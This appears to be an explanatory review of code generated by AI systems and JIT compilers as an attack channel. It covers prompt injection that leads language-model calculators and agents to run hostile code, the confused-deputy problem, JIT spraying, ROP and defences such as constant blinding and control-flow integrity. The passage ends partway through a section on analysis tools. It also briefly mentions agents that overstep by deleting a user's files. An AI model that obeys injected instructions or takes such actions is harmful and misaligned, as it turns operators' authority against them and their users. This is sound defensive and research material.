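# Generated code as an attack channel in AI systems that write and execute code

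## How generated output becomes running code

Some software produces code and then runs it. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running. A data-analysis assistant built on a large language model turns a question into a short script and executes it. A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop. It generates and runs code many times during one task. The output of these systems may be machine code, a script, an arithmetic expression, a database query or a structured request to call a function. *Generated artefact* is a convenient name for all of these, since another component will interpret each one.

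In an ordinary program, developers write and ship the code, and users then supply only data. An outsider who wants to run their own code on the machine (remote code execution, or RCE) typically has to send the code in as data and then exploit a flaw, such as a memory error, that makes the processor treat it as instructions. In a system that executes its own output, one component writes code and another runs it as part of normal operation. An attacker therefore only has to influence what the trusted component writes and doesn't need to deliver any code.

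### From a question to a Python interpreter

Suppose a web application answers maths questions. A user asks how much compound interest 2,400 euros will earn in six years at 3.5 per cent. The application places the question in a prompt that tells a language model to reply with a Python expression, and the model returns `2400 * 1.035**6 - 2400`. The server passes that string to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates a string as a Python expression, and the user sees 550.21. This design is appealing because an interpreter does arithmetic reliably, which early language models did not.

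Security analysts describe such a path by its source and its sink. The *source* is the point where data that an attacker can influence enters the program, here the question box. The *sink* is the operation where the data can do harm, here the call to `eval`. *Taint* is a mark that an analysis tool puts on data from an untrusted source and follows through the program, raising an alarm if the marked data reaches a sink. In the calculator, the model generates new characters, so the user's own need not reach `eval`. A tool that follows copied strings therefore loses track of the user's influence at the model, even though that influence still reaches `eval`.

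LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, once included a calculator named llm_math, which had a model write code to answer a user's math question and then ran that code in a full Python interpreter. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains how the chip maker's red team (staff who attack systems to find their flaws) took control of the component. The design naively assumed that the prompt around the question would limit the model to mathematical code. Instead of a math question, the team submitted an instruction to output particular Python code. The model output that code and llm_math ran it, so the team had effectively written the code itself, although every step worked as designed.

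The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. Several parties had found the problem independently, and the first public report dates from January 2023, so it cannot have been hard to find. The red team's demonstration used text-davinci-003, a long-obsolete OpenAI model, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would comply with such a request. The design flaw does not depend on the model, though, and developers have kept repeating it. In later advice, the NVIDIA team still listed running model output through `eval` or `exec` with too little isolation among the most serious recurring issues.

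Code that reaches the interpreter runs with the privileges of the process that evaluates it, which for the calculator are those of the server's account. The attacker's expression can read any file that account can read, including any passwords and keys in the configuration, and can open connections from inside the operator's network. The person who typed the question had none of these rights. A *sandbox*, which limits the files, network addresses and system calls a running program can reach, would restrict what the hostile code could do, though the code would still run. The sink, `eval`, accepts any Python expression, but the task needs only numbers and operators. With a parser that accepts only arithmetic, the same request would produce at worst an error or a wrong sum.

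### Instructions and data in one stream

The attack on the calculator is a *prompt injection*, which is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if the text arrives in a file, a web page or the result of a tool. *LLM01*, an entry in an earlier edition of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) risk list, also calls the direct form jailbreaking, though many writers use that word only for getting a model past its content rules.

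The calculator becomes a target for indirect injection if its developers let users upload an invoice and ask for the total. An attacker can write an invoice that contains an instruction to the model, perhaps in text hidden from human readers, and send it to someone who uses the application. That person makes an honest request, and the attacker never visits the site. Indirect injection therefore lets a stranger attack both the operator and the user, whereas in direct injection the user attacks the operator and gains nothing if the calculator runs on their own laptop.

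Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built. An attacker can place instructions on a web page that a search will retrieve, email them to an assistant that processes the inbox, or put them in a public code repository that a code-completion model will read. The paper compares a model's processing of retrieved text to arbitrary code execution in classical security.

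The reason is that a model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes. The developer's instructions usually come first, then perhaps a description of the available tools, the user's question and the contents of the invoice. Markers may separate these parts, and training can make the model more likely to follow the developer than the invoice. But the markers are tokens too, and training only shifts probabilities. No step in the computation prevents words in the invoice from acting as an instruction. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; version 2.0, January 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the same explanation for why a user's input can override a manufacturer's rules.

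SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Web developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately so that it never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for models. David C points out that a model contains neither data nor instructions, only a next token to predict, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof. Researchers are trying to train models to prioritise instructions and to mark data as data, but David C sees such methods as adding a distinction to a technology that does not have one.

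### The confused deputy

The wider pattern is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

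A *confused deputy* is a program with privileges that someone without them gets it to use on their behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from both the user who had started it and its own licence, and could not specify which of the two a given write relied on. He insisted that the code for the debugging output had been correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the compiler its licence.

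The calculator's server is a deputy in this sense. It holds the operator's authority over files, keys and network, but acts for a user who is authorised only to request a calculation. When it evaluates the user's expression, it uses the operator's authority to carry out the user's wishes. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to write to it, so that the debugging output could go only where the user was entitled to send it. This remedy works for the software around a model but hardly for the model itself. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a separate item, whereas a model receives everything in one stream and cannot reliably match each phrase to an authority, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

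Designers therefore have to limit the authority from outside. NVIDIA's red team recommended that every call to an external service run with the lowest privilege of anyone who has contributed text to the prompt. For the calculator with uploads, that person is the stranger who wrote the invoice, who should have almost no privileges on the server. The rule is strict and reduces functionality. An assistant could no longer use its owner's more powerful tools while reading mail from outsiders.

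### Three routes to execution

A model outputs text and cannot run anything by itself. The *harness* is the conventional software that builds the model's input, parses its output and carries out the actions requested in that output. How a generated artefact comes to run depends on what the harness does with it.

In the simplest arrangement, the harness executes the artefact immediately, as the calculator does. NVIDIA's team exploited a LangChain component that did this with database queries, turning questions into SQL and running the result. Parameterised queries help only partly, because they protect the values inside a command, and here the model writes the command itself. A browser can also be the interpreter. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a model that returns JavaScript, which then runs in the browser of whoever views the answer.

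A *tool call*, by contrast, is structured output that names an existing function and supplies its arguments, and the harness then calls the function. The attacker contributes no program but can influence which function runs and with what arguments, so all the code that runs may be legitimate and already installed. Another LangChain component in the NVIDIA study sent requests to a web service, and injected text redirected the request to a different address. The attacker could then use the server's network position to reach systems closed to outsiders.

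*Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) traces a calculator that combined a tool call with immediate execution. LoLLMs, an open-source interface to many models, included in the model's standing instructions a description of a function named `calculate` that took an expression. To use it, the model had to output a block of JSON, a common text format for structured data, with the function's name and parameters. The harness searched the output for such a block, parsed it, looked up the name in a table and called the function with the expression. The function passed the expression to `eval`, and the result went back to the model, which wrote the answer.

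The developers had foreseen some danger and restricted `eval` to a list of mathematical names. The restriction failed because Python's own objects offer many ways to reach facilities that such a list leaves out. A restriction inside a language is much weaker than a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The model did not comply with Reiner's first attempts, and he had to reword the request before it produced the call. But the harness checked only whether a call had the right format, so stopping a malicious call before it ran depended on the model refusing to produce it. Reiner reported the flaw, and the developers fixed it.

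A coding agent makes tool calls in a loop. The harness adds the result of each call to the prompt, so every file the agent opens and every command's output is a new source, and the next shell command is a new sink. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, advised developers to assume that attackers may control the model that drives an agent, and to choose the agent's tools accordingly.

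Generated code can also be stored and run later. For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant for the interest function after the assistant has read a repository that an attacker prepared. The developer saves the result. A colleague's laptop runs it the next day, a build server runs it that night, and customers run it a month later. Stored code runs with the privileges of whoever runs it, which may far exceed the assistant's own. A sandbox around the assistant does not protect the people who run the code later. However, a person or a tool has time to review stored code before it runs, which immediate execution does not allow.

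*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories. It distinguishes artefacts that a model generates for a sink, tools and arguments that the model selects, and output that later software renders or parses unsafely. This scheme works well for tracing a flaw inside one application, but it has no separate class for stored code and so leaves out the changes of machine, time and privileges that make such code a distinct problem.

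### Where the subject ends

Many vulnerabilities in AI software have nothing to do with generated output. Ma and colleagues give the example of a library that runs hidden code when someone loads a doctored model file. The attack works without the model generating anything, and the weakness, trusting a file's contents, was familiar long before language models. Such cases are hard to distinguish from the calculator in public records. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that the metadata of GitHub's security advisories includes the package, the severity and the type of code-level weakness, but not whether the flaw was reached through a model.

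Two other problems can have effects like those of these attacks, but no attacker shapes the output. One is insecure code that a model writes by mistake. If the calculator's developer asks for a login page, the model may produce one with an SQL injection flaw that somebody later exploits. The other is an agent that oversteps, for instance by deleting files that its user wanted to keep. The OWASP list covers this under excessive agency. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks it third, with prompt injection first. Excessive agency overlaps with these attacks because broad permissions allow damage with or without an attacker. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that the work is to contain what "a fooled agent" can reach.

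A model sometimes recommends a software package that does not exist. This is only a mistake until an attacker publishes a malicious package under the invented name. The next developer who follows the same recommendation then installs the attacker's code, even though the attacker never touched the model or its prompt.

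## Exploits built against just-in-time compilers

Researchers were attacking just-in-time compilers through the code they generate more than ten years before developers gave language models an interpreter. The usual target is the web browser, which downloads JavaScript programs from the sites a user visits and translates the parts that run most often into machine code. JavaScript doesn't let a page read the user's files or choose a memory address to write to. An attacker therefore starts with a restricted program and tries to turn it into unrestricted machine code that runs with the privileges of the browser process.

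Nearly all the evidence consists of working exploits that researchers build against one version of one program. Each one proves that the attack is possible on that target, but is weak evidence of how often criminals use the technique or how easily it transfers to other targets. JIT spraying, the best-known of these attacks, took five years to move from desktop processors to phone processors.

### Non-executable memory and return-oriented programming

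Programs written in C and C++, including browsers, do not automatically check that incoming data fits the space reserved for it. In the classic attack, an intruder sent input that contained machine code and was long enough to overwrite an address the program would later jump to. The new address pointed to the intruder's code.

Data Execution Prevention (DEP) stops attackers from running code they have injected into a program's data. Each page of memory, typically 4,096 bytes, has a setting that determines whether its contents may run as code. The operating system withholds that permission from the stack and the heap, where programs keep their working data, and terminates a program that tries to run code there. A related rule, W^X ("write xor execute"), lets a page be writable or executable but not both at once.

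Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the program, its libraries, the stack and the heap at random positions, so an attacker who manages to redirect execution doesn't know which address to choose. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) describes two weaknesses. A 32-bit system has so few possible positions that an attacker can try them by brute force. The usual form of ASLR also moves each library as a block, so a bug that discloses one address inside a library reveals the position of everything else in it.

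DEP stops attackers from running code they inject, but the program's own code must remain executable. Return-oriented programming (ROP), which Hovav Shacham introduced in 2007, builds an attack out of that code by exploiting the way functions return. When one function calls another, the processor puts the address of the caller's next instruction on the stack, and a register called the stack pointer holds the position of the latest entry. The return instruction at the end of the called function reads the address at that position, moves the pointer to the next entry and jumps to the address it read.

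Suppose an attacker has filled part of the stack with addresses they chose. The first leads to a gadget, a few legitimate instructions in some library that load a number into a register and end with a return. That return fetches the second address, which might lead to a gadget that adds two registers. The next return fetches the third address, where a gadget stores the sum. The list of addresses works as a program, with the gadgets as its instructions and the stack pointer tracking the current position. DEP does not prevent this, because the processor only reads the attacker's data and executes code that was already there. (An attack on a language-model agent can chain legitimate tools in a similar way.) An attacker who can write only to the heap needs one more gadget, a stack pivot, which moves the stack pointer to the list.

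Gadgets are plentiful on x86 processors, the family used in most desktop computers, because x86 instructions vary in length and can begin at any byte. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor decodes the remaining bytes as different instructions. *librando* (Homescu, Brunthaler and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of `FF C3`, the hexadecimal encoding of the instruction that adds one to the register EBX, in which `C3` alone is a return instruction. The paper adds that an attacker who writes the script can make a JIT compiler produce whatever gadgets the libraries lack.

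ROP needs exact addresses, which ASLR hides. An attacker who faces both protections must either learn where the code is or fill so much memory with useful code that a guessed address is likely to work.

### JIT spraying

A JIT compiler has to write machine code into memory and then let the processor execute it, so it needs an exception to DEP and W^X. Its output is also predictable because it translates the same script the same way each time. *Interpreter Exploitation* (Blazakis, 2010) describes an attack that used both properties against Adobe Flash Player, a browser plug-in that Adobe discontinued in 2020. Flash ran programs written in ActionScript, and its JIT compiler copied numerical constants from those programs straight into executable memory.

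A harmless constant is enough to show the mechanism. Take a script that combines a variable with the number `0x3C909090` by exclusive or (XOR), an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the variable is in the register EAX, the compiler produces five bytes: `35` for the operation, followed by the constant with its lowest byte first. A script that repeats the operation yields a run of identical instructions:

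```
35 90 90 90 3C    XOR EAX, 0x3C909090
35 90 90 90 3C    XOR EAX, 0x3C909090
```

If execution enters this run one byte late, the processor finds different instructions in the same memory:

```
90       no operation
90       no operation
90       no operation
3C 35    compare the low byte of EAX with 0x35
```

The comparison only sets status flags. It is there to consume the byte `35`, which would otherwise start the next intended XOR and return the processor to the script's real code. The pattern repeats until the run ends. An attacker would replace some of the `90` bytes with useful instructions, each at most three bytes long. The compiler has made no error, and the script is legal arithmetic.

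Spraying overcomes address space layout randomization (ASLR) by filling a large part of memory with copies of the function. The script makes the compiler produce these copies, each beginning with a long run of no-operation instructions. A jump to a random address within the copies has a nearly 80 per cent chance of working, since four of every five bytes are suitable entry points.

Compiled JavaScript or ActionScript enters its own functions at the beginning, so the attacker needs a separate bug to make the processor jump to the hidden instructions. This is usually a memory error in the browser or a plug-in. JIT spraying makes such a bug much more useful. By contrast, the language-model calculators in the previous section executed the hostile expression as part of their normal operation.

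Blazakis also reduced the guessing with a technique he named pointer inference. Flash represented small integers by their values and other objects by their memory addresses, and its dictionaries sorted entries by these numbers. A script could fill a dictionary with known integers, add an object and see which two integers it appeared between. This revealed most of the object's address, which ActionScript has no command to look up. With further manipulation of memory, the script could then work out where the compiled code was.

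The complete process took five to ten minutes. On Windows Vista with Internet Explorer 8, a plain spray at a predictable address also worked if the browser had been lightly used. Blazakis admitted that the attack was "not at all straightforward" and needed several flaws. He took this as a sign that DEP and ASLR had made exploitation harder. Other researchers soon extended JIT spraying to the x86 versions of the JavaScript compilers in Safari and Firefox.

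### Constant blinding

The most direct defence is to keep the script's constants out of executable memory. Constant blinding does this with a random key that the compiler picks while it is translating the script. If *c* is the constant and *k* the key, the compiler emits *c* XOR *k* and *k* as two separate constants. Applying both has the same effect as applying *c*, because

(*c* XOR *k*) XOR *k* = *c*.

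With the key `0x5A17C3E8`, for example, the constant `0x3C909090` becomes `0x66875378`. The compiled code applies `0x66875378` and then `0x5A17C3E8`, which gives the same result as the original constant. The bytes in memory no longer include the run of `90`s, and the attacker can't choose constants that would restore it without knowing the key. If each of *n* constants is *k* bits long and has its own random key, the chance of predicting all the keys is 2 to the power of −*kn*.

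In *A Call to ARMs* (2017), Lian, Shacham and Savage added full constant blinding to SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The blinding slowed standard benchmarks by an average of 1.39 per cent on 64-bit x86 processors and 3.99 per cent on 32-bit ARM processors. Browser makers had blinded only some constants. V8, the engine in Chrome, blinded only those above `0x1FFFF`, and only where the code moved them into a register or pushed them onto the stack. Blazakis's constants appear mainly in XOR instructions, so V8's blinding would not have stopped even the original attack. Internet Explorer's engine blinded every constant above `0xFFFF`, but other researchers built ROP gadgets from the smaller ones.

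JavaScriptCore, the engine in Safari, exempted certain values from blinding and blinded each remaining constant with a probability of only 1 in 64. This offers some protection against an attack that needs a long chain of constants, since a hundred in a row would all go unblinded only about one time in five. But if an attack needs a single constant, that constant goes unblinded 63 times out of 64.

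### JIT spraying on phones

*Too LeJIT to Quit* (Lian, Shacham and Savage, 2015) gave the first demonstration of JIT spraying on an ARM processor. Safari on the iPhone was an attractive target because Apple's system required a cryptographic signature on every page of executable code except those that Safari's JIT compiler produced. The demonstration used a Linux build of Safari's JavaScript engine.

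ARM processors do not let a jump land on any byte, so Blazakis's trick does not carry over directly. But JavaScriptCore emitted a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit instructions, and a jump into the second half of a 32-bit instruction could make the processor run a different, 16-bit instruction. Lian and colleagues could not find a practical way to string these hidden instructions into a long program, so they used one that stored a chosen value at a chosen address and did everything else in JavaScript. The script called this gadget almost like a function, got control back and called it again with different values. They named the technique gadget chaining. Unlike in ROP, each gadget returns to the attacker's script, which can use ordinary loops and conditions to decide what to do next.

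They estimated the attack's success rate by multiplying four probabilities. They assumed that the bug that redirects execution always worked (a probability of 1). The script could fill 19.1 per cent of a 32-bit address space before the browser crashed, the gadget was at the expected position on its page in 97.8 per cent of cases, and the constant escaped blinding in 63 cases out of 64. The product is 18.4 per cent for a blind guess. The estimate rose to 35.6 per cent if the attacker could also learn the exact limits of the sprayed region. Blinding 1 constant in 64 reduced the chance of success by less than 2 per cent.

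Full constant blinding would have defeated this gadget, but the attack on V8 in the 2017 paper needs no constants from the script. When a function has more variables than the processor has registers, the compiler must save some of them to the stack with a store instruction. The attacker writes such a function and sprays many copies of it. Using a bug that redirects execution and sets two registers, the attacker can then make the same store instruction write chosen data to a chosen address. This was the first JIT spraying attack in which the processor decoded the instructions as the compiler intended.

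The researchers also arranged memory so that most wrong guesses landed on a return instruction, which meant the browser kept running and the script could try a little further along. Because V8 limited compiled code to 256 megabytes, they estimated the chance of picking a region with sprayed code at about 6 per cent, or 12 per cent for an attacker who could exclude half the address space.

In a 2015 paper, Lian and colleagues concluded that all major smartphone browsers, on almost two billion devices, were vulnerable to this style of attack. They were vulnerable only to an attacker who already had a suitable memory bug. The paper assumes such a bug, and the researchers planted one in V8 for their exploit of that engine. They showed that the compiler's output would let an attacker turn such a bug into arbitrary code execution.

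### Randomising the rest of the code

The V8 attack depends on which registers the compiler chooses, where it keeps local variables and how far the store instruction is from the start of the function. Diversification randomizes these details. The compiler can insert instructions that do nothing (no-ops), shuffle the registers, shift the positions of variables in a function's call frame or leave a random gap before each piece of compiled code.

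Lian and colleagues implemented all of these in SpiderMonkey alongside constant blinding. The first four rows below give an attack's estimated chance of success with the defence, as a percentage of its chance without it. The last two give the average slowdown in per cent; a negative figure means the benchmarks ran slightly faster.

| | Constant blinding | Random no-operations | Random registers | Random call frames | Random gaps |
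|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash on x86 (Blazakis) | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 30.1 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
| JavaScriptCore on ARM | 0.0015 | 3.74 | 1.79 | 100 | 0.39 |
| V8 on ARM | 100 | 3.70 | 0.91 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| SpiderMonkey on ARM | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶¹ | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.000025 | 100 | 100 |
| Slowdown, 64-bit x86 | 1.39 | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.52 | −1.15 |
| Slowdown, 32-bit ARM | 3.99 | 1.59 | 0.78 | −1.06 | 0.34 |

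Constant blinding practically eliminates three of the attacks but has no effect on the fourth. The paper therefore recommends using all five defences at full strength, which added an overhead of 4.56 per cent on x86 and 4.88 per cent on ARM. Compiled code also grew by 8.6 and 18.2 per cent respectively. The remaining chances of success were calculated for four known attacks, each against a single defence. Nobody tried to design a new attack against the hardened engine, so the very small probabilities in the table measure how poorly the old exploits work against it and can't be read as the odds for a determined attacker.

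Homescu and colleagues designed librando, a library that attaches to a compiler from outside, to avoid the work of building randomisation into each compiler. It makes the compiler's output non-executable, disassembles and randomises the code, and runs the new copy. It inserts a no-operation after an instruction with a probability of one half, and blinds constants by subtraction and addition because an XOR would disturb the processor's status flags.

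Librando slowed a set of Java benchmarks by 15 per cent on average. V8's own benchmarks ran 3.5 times slower, and one further Java test took about 70 times as long. Most of the slowdown came from working outside the compiler. Even when librando rewrote the code without randomising it, V8's benchmarks ran 2.7 times slower, because librando had to intercept jumps and keep the original code in place in case the compiler inspected or modified it. These figures are not exactly comparable with those for SpiderMonkey, because Lian and colleagues used other benchmarks and inserted no-operations only one time in eight.

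### Writing to the code cache

Both gadget-chaining attacks ended by overwriting compiled code, which was possible because JavaScriptCore and V8 always kept that code writable and executable. The engines did so for speed. JavaScript variables have no declared types, so a compiler keeps patching its earlier output as it learns which types occur. *RockJIT* (Niu and Tan, 2014) reports that V8 installed new code about 50 times a second. Changing the page's permissions before and after each patch requires calls to the operating system, which take time.

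SpiderMonkey patched its code less often, and in late 2015 its developers introduced a form of W^X. Compiled code is normally executable and read-only. When the engine needs to modify a piece of code, it makes that piece writable and non-executable until the change is done. This slowed the engine by less than 1 per cent on two benchmark suites and by at most 4 per cent on a third. V8's developers told Lian and colleagues that some of V8's patching was too important for performance to give up.

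Alternating permissions leave a short interval in which the code is writable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed in *Exploiting and Protecting Dynamic Code Generation* that an attacker can use this interval if the program has several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Web pages can start additional threads through a browser feature called Web Workers. One thread gets the engine to update some code, which makes that code writable. Another thread uses a memory bug to write the attacker's instructions there before the engine removes write permission. The engine then restores execution permission to memory that contains the attacker's code.

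This code-cache injection revives the attack that DEP had ended, and the attacker doesn't have to hide instructions inside constants. Song and colleagues built a proof-of-concept exploit against browsers with Web Workers. Lian and colleagues note a practical obstacle: the attacker has to know in advance which address will become writable, whereas attackers resort to spraying because they don't know such addresses.

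Another approach gives the same physical memory two addresses, one writable and the other executable. No address is ever both, so there is no interval to exploit. Mozilla's developers tried this within a single process, with an overhead of about 1 per cent, but did not release it because a bug that disclosed both addresses would have made it useless. Song and colleagues moved the compiler into a separate process, leaving the process that runs the script with a read-only view of the code. They describe the overhead as small, and Lian and colleagues put it at 16.6 per cent. A similar design, Lobotomy, had an average overhead of 387 per cent.

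Protecting the code from changes does not stop an attacker who can use it as it stands, as the SpiderMonkey attack in the table shows. The attack made the engine emit ordinary 32-bit ARM instructions, then switched the processor into a mode that reads each one as two 16-bit instructions. The first of each pair performed a small operation and the second jumped to another pair. These pairs formed an interpreter for a minimal computer whose only instruction subtracts two numbers and branches if the result is not zero, which is enough for any computation in principle. The attack could not produce a system call, the request by which a program asks the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so a real attacker would have had to use one already in the browser's code.

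### Reading randomised code

Randomisation also fails once an attacker can read the randomised code. Around 2012, researchers were proposing fine-grained versions of ASLR that would shuffle functions or even single instructions, so that one leaked address would no longer reveal the layout of a whole library. Snow and colleagues countered with just-in-time code reuse, in which the attacking script assembles a ROP program while it runs, from whatever code it finds on the victim's machine. Despite its name, the technique is distinct from JIT spraying and does not require a JIT compiler in the victim's browser.

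The attack requires a bug that lets the script read memory at any address, and one address known to contain code. The script cannot search memory at random, because reading an unused address would crash the browser. But if an address contains code, the rest of its page is readable. The script reads that page, decodes the instructions and follows the destinations of calls and jumps to further pages. In these pages it looks for gadgets and for the two Windows functions that let a program find all others. A small compiler in the script then translates the attacker's commands into a list of gadget addresses, and the script exploits a memory bug again to run the gadgets in that list.

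Snow and colleagues exploited a real vulnerability in Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7 to open the Windows calculator, the customary harmless proof that an exploit works. The attack took 22.5 seconds, and the script had found everything it needed after reading 50 pages of memory. They had no public vulnerability for Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8, so they wrote a faulty plug-in. The attack then took 15.4 seconds with one planted flaw and 2.3 seconds with another that made reading memory easier. The evidence is therefore strongest for Internet Explorer 8, and the other runs mainly show how much the speed depends on the bug.

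The researchers had less opportunity to test the claim about fine-grained randomisation, because programs they processed with an available randomising tool crashed. Instead, they loaded 52 randomised libraries into a test program and searched a snapshot of its memory for gadgets. They found slightly more than in the original libraries, because the tool had accidentally created new gadgets while destroying old ones. Replacing gadgets this way does not hinder an attacker who collects them after randomisation.

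One possible defence is to shuffle the code again before the attacker can use what the script has read. Snow and colleagues cite a scheme for operating-system kernels that added nearly 50 per cent overhead when it ran every second and more than 10 per cent when it ran every five seconds. Their fastest attack on Internet Explorer would fit well within the five-second interval. Researchers were still working on how to measure the timing of such attacks and defences in 2020, when Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues published *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*.

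### Control-flow integrity

All the attacks described so far redirect execution to a place where the program would never normally go. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts where execution can go. Before the program runs, an analysis builds a graph of the jumps, calls and returns the program can legitimately make. Destinations fixed in the code need no check, but CFI inserts one before each jump, call or return whose destination is calculated while the program runs. This includes every return that takes its address from the stack.

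The protection depends on how precise the graph is. Under coarse-grained CFI, many branches share one large set of permitted destinations, so any call through a pointer might be allowed to reach the start of any function. Researchers have built ROP attacks that stay within these limits. Fine-grained CFI gives each branch its own set, which leaves an attacker far fewer ways to link gadgets. With a JIT compiler, however, much of the code doesn't exist when the analysis is done.

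NaCl-JIT, an earlier system, divided all code into chunks of, for example, 32 bytes and let calculated jumps reach only the beginning of a chunk. The compiler had to pad its output with no-operations to fit, and V8 ran about 51 per cent slower. Niu and Tan's RockJIT treats each newly compiled piece of code as a module with its own small control-flow graph and merges that graph into the table of permitted destinations. It applies fine-grained rules to the compiler and coarser ones to the compiler's output. Their version of V8 ran 14.6 per cent slower than the original, or 9 per cent slower on the benchmarks that NaCl-JIT's developers had used. Adapting V8 meant changing about 800 lines, or 0.14 per cent of its source code. For programs without a JIT compiler, Penn State's project page, *Modular Control-Flow Integrity (MCFI)*, lists the underlying method's overhead as around 5 per cent.

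To stop JIT spraying, RockJIT leaves the bytes `35 90 90 90 3C` in memory unchanged, unlike constant blinding, but its table contains no destination in the middle of an instruction, so a redirected jump can't enter one byte late. This defence doesn't rely on a secret key that an attacker might guess or read. It would also block the V8 attack on ARM, as long as the table doesn't list the store instruction as a destination. Against just-in-time code reuse, Niu and Tan (2015) proposed treating the entire browser as a JIT compiler and protecting it with RockJIT and three further measures. A script could still find gadgets, but chaining them would be much harder.

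Lian and colleagues were concerned that an attacker might follow only the routes RockJIT permits and still reach a dangerous operation. RockJIT keeps no shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses, so a function may return to a permitted place other than the one that called it. It also lets the JavaScript engine make most system calls directly and relies on the engine to report which destinations in new code are valid. Lian and colleagues based their concern on published attacks against control-flow integrity (CFI) in other programs and did not build an exploit against RockJIT.

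Browser makers chose which defences to adopt largely by their effect on speed. Engines compete on benchmarks, and Lian and colleagues thought a slowdown like NaCl-JIT's unacceptable for a mainstream browser. By the time of their 2017 paper, very few of the proposed defences had reached released browsers, mostly in partial versions that had little effect on speed. The first targets, Flash and Internet Explorer, have since gone out of use. The results for V8, JavaScriptCore and SpiderMonkey come from versions that are now about ten years old, so the reported success rates of the attacks cannot be assumed to hold for the browsers of 2026.

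## Program analysis that traces model output to execution

Researchers built each of those browser exploits by hand for one version of one program. Applications based on language models are easier to survey in bulk because many are open-source Python projects, and the dangerous step is often a call to a well-known function such as `eval`. Since 2024, several research groups have written tools that search this code for paths from a prompt to an interpreter.

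The tools use static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. It builds a call graph, a record of which functions call each other, and searches backwards from each sink for a function that an outsider can reach. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs, which for an agent are requests in everyday language, and checks whether any triggers the sink. Static analysis can report a path that no real input could take, whereas a fuzzer's finding includes an input that worked. As with the browser exploits, a confirmed finding proves only that the path exists in the version tested, and none of these studies measured real-world attacks.

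### A call chain with a model in the middle

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, describe a flaw that they found in a popular open-source agent and that its developers have since patched. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```
def chat(request):                        # source
    reply = model.invoke(request)
    tool = TOOLS[reply["tool"]]
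    return tool.run(reply["content"])

class PermissionCheck:
    def search(self, content):            # reached through run()
        if "source_doc" in content:
            return eval(text_after_colon(content))   # sink
```

The user asks for a document search. The model replies with the name of a tool and some content for it, and the harness looks up the tool and runs it. If the content includes a certain keyword, part of it goes to `eval`.

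An ordinary taint tracker follows `request` into `model.invoke` but, as with the calculator, can't track it through the call. It misses the flaw if it treats the reply as clean. Treating the whole reply as tainted lets it continue tracking, but it then also flags values that no user could make harmful.

The lookup in `TOOLS` creates another gap. The next function to run depends on a word that the model writes at run time, so a call graph built from the source has no link from `chat` to `search`. A backward search from `eval` stops at `search`.

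One way round the first gap is to end the analysis at the prompt, before the model. Psalm, an analyser for PHP, has a warning called *TaintedLlmPrompt* that treats the prompt as the sink and appears when user input can reach it. The warning is a reasonable sign of possible prompt injection, but almost any chatbot would trigger it, and it does not show whether the model's answer is ever executed.

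Another approach is to start the analysis at the model's output. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces generated values towards sensitive operations, then uses a DeepSeek model to help check the candidates. Such an analysis can show that model output reaches a sink, but this does not establish that an outsider can control that output. DST (2026), a draft document about another tool, reports that TaintP2X found 101 taint paths in 75 repositories and had a recall of 77.1 per cent, meaning that it found about three-quarters of the flaws it should have found. These figures are second-hand and come without a false-positive rate, so they carry less weight than the results below.

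### LLMSmith's search of frameworks and applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* as the first systematic study of these flaws. Their tool, LLMSmith, searched 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build applications. It follows function calls but does not track the flow of data. Starting from a sink such as `exec`, it uses text matching to find files that mention the function, builds a call graph for those files alone and identifies the callers. It repeats this for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. A person then checks whether the resulting chain is exploitable.

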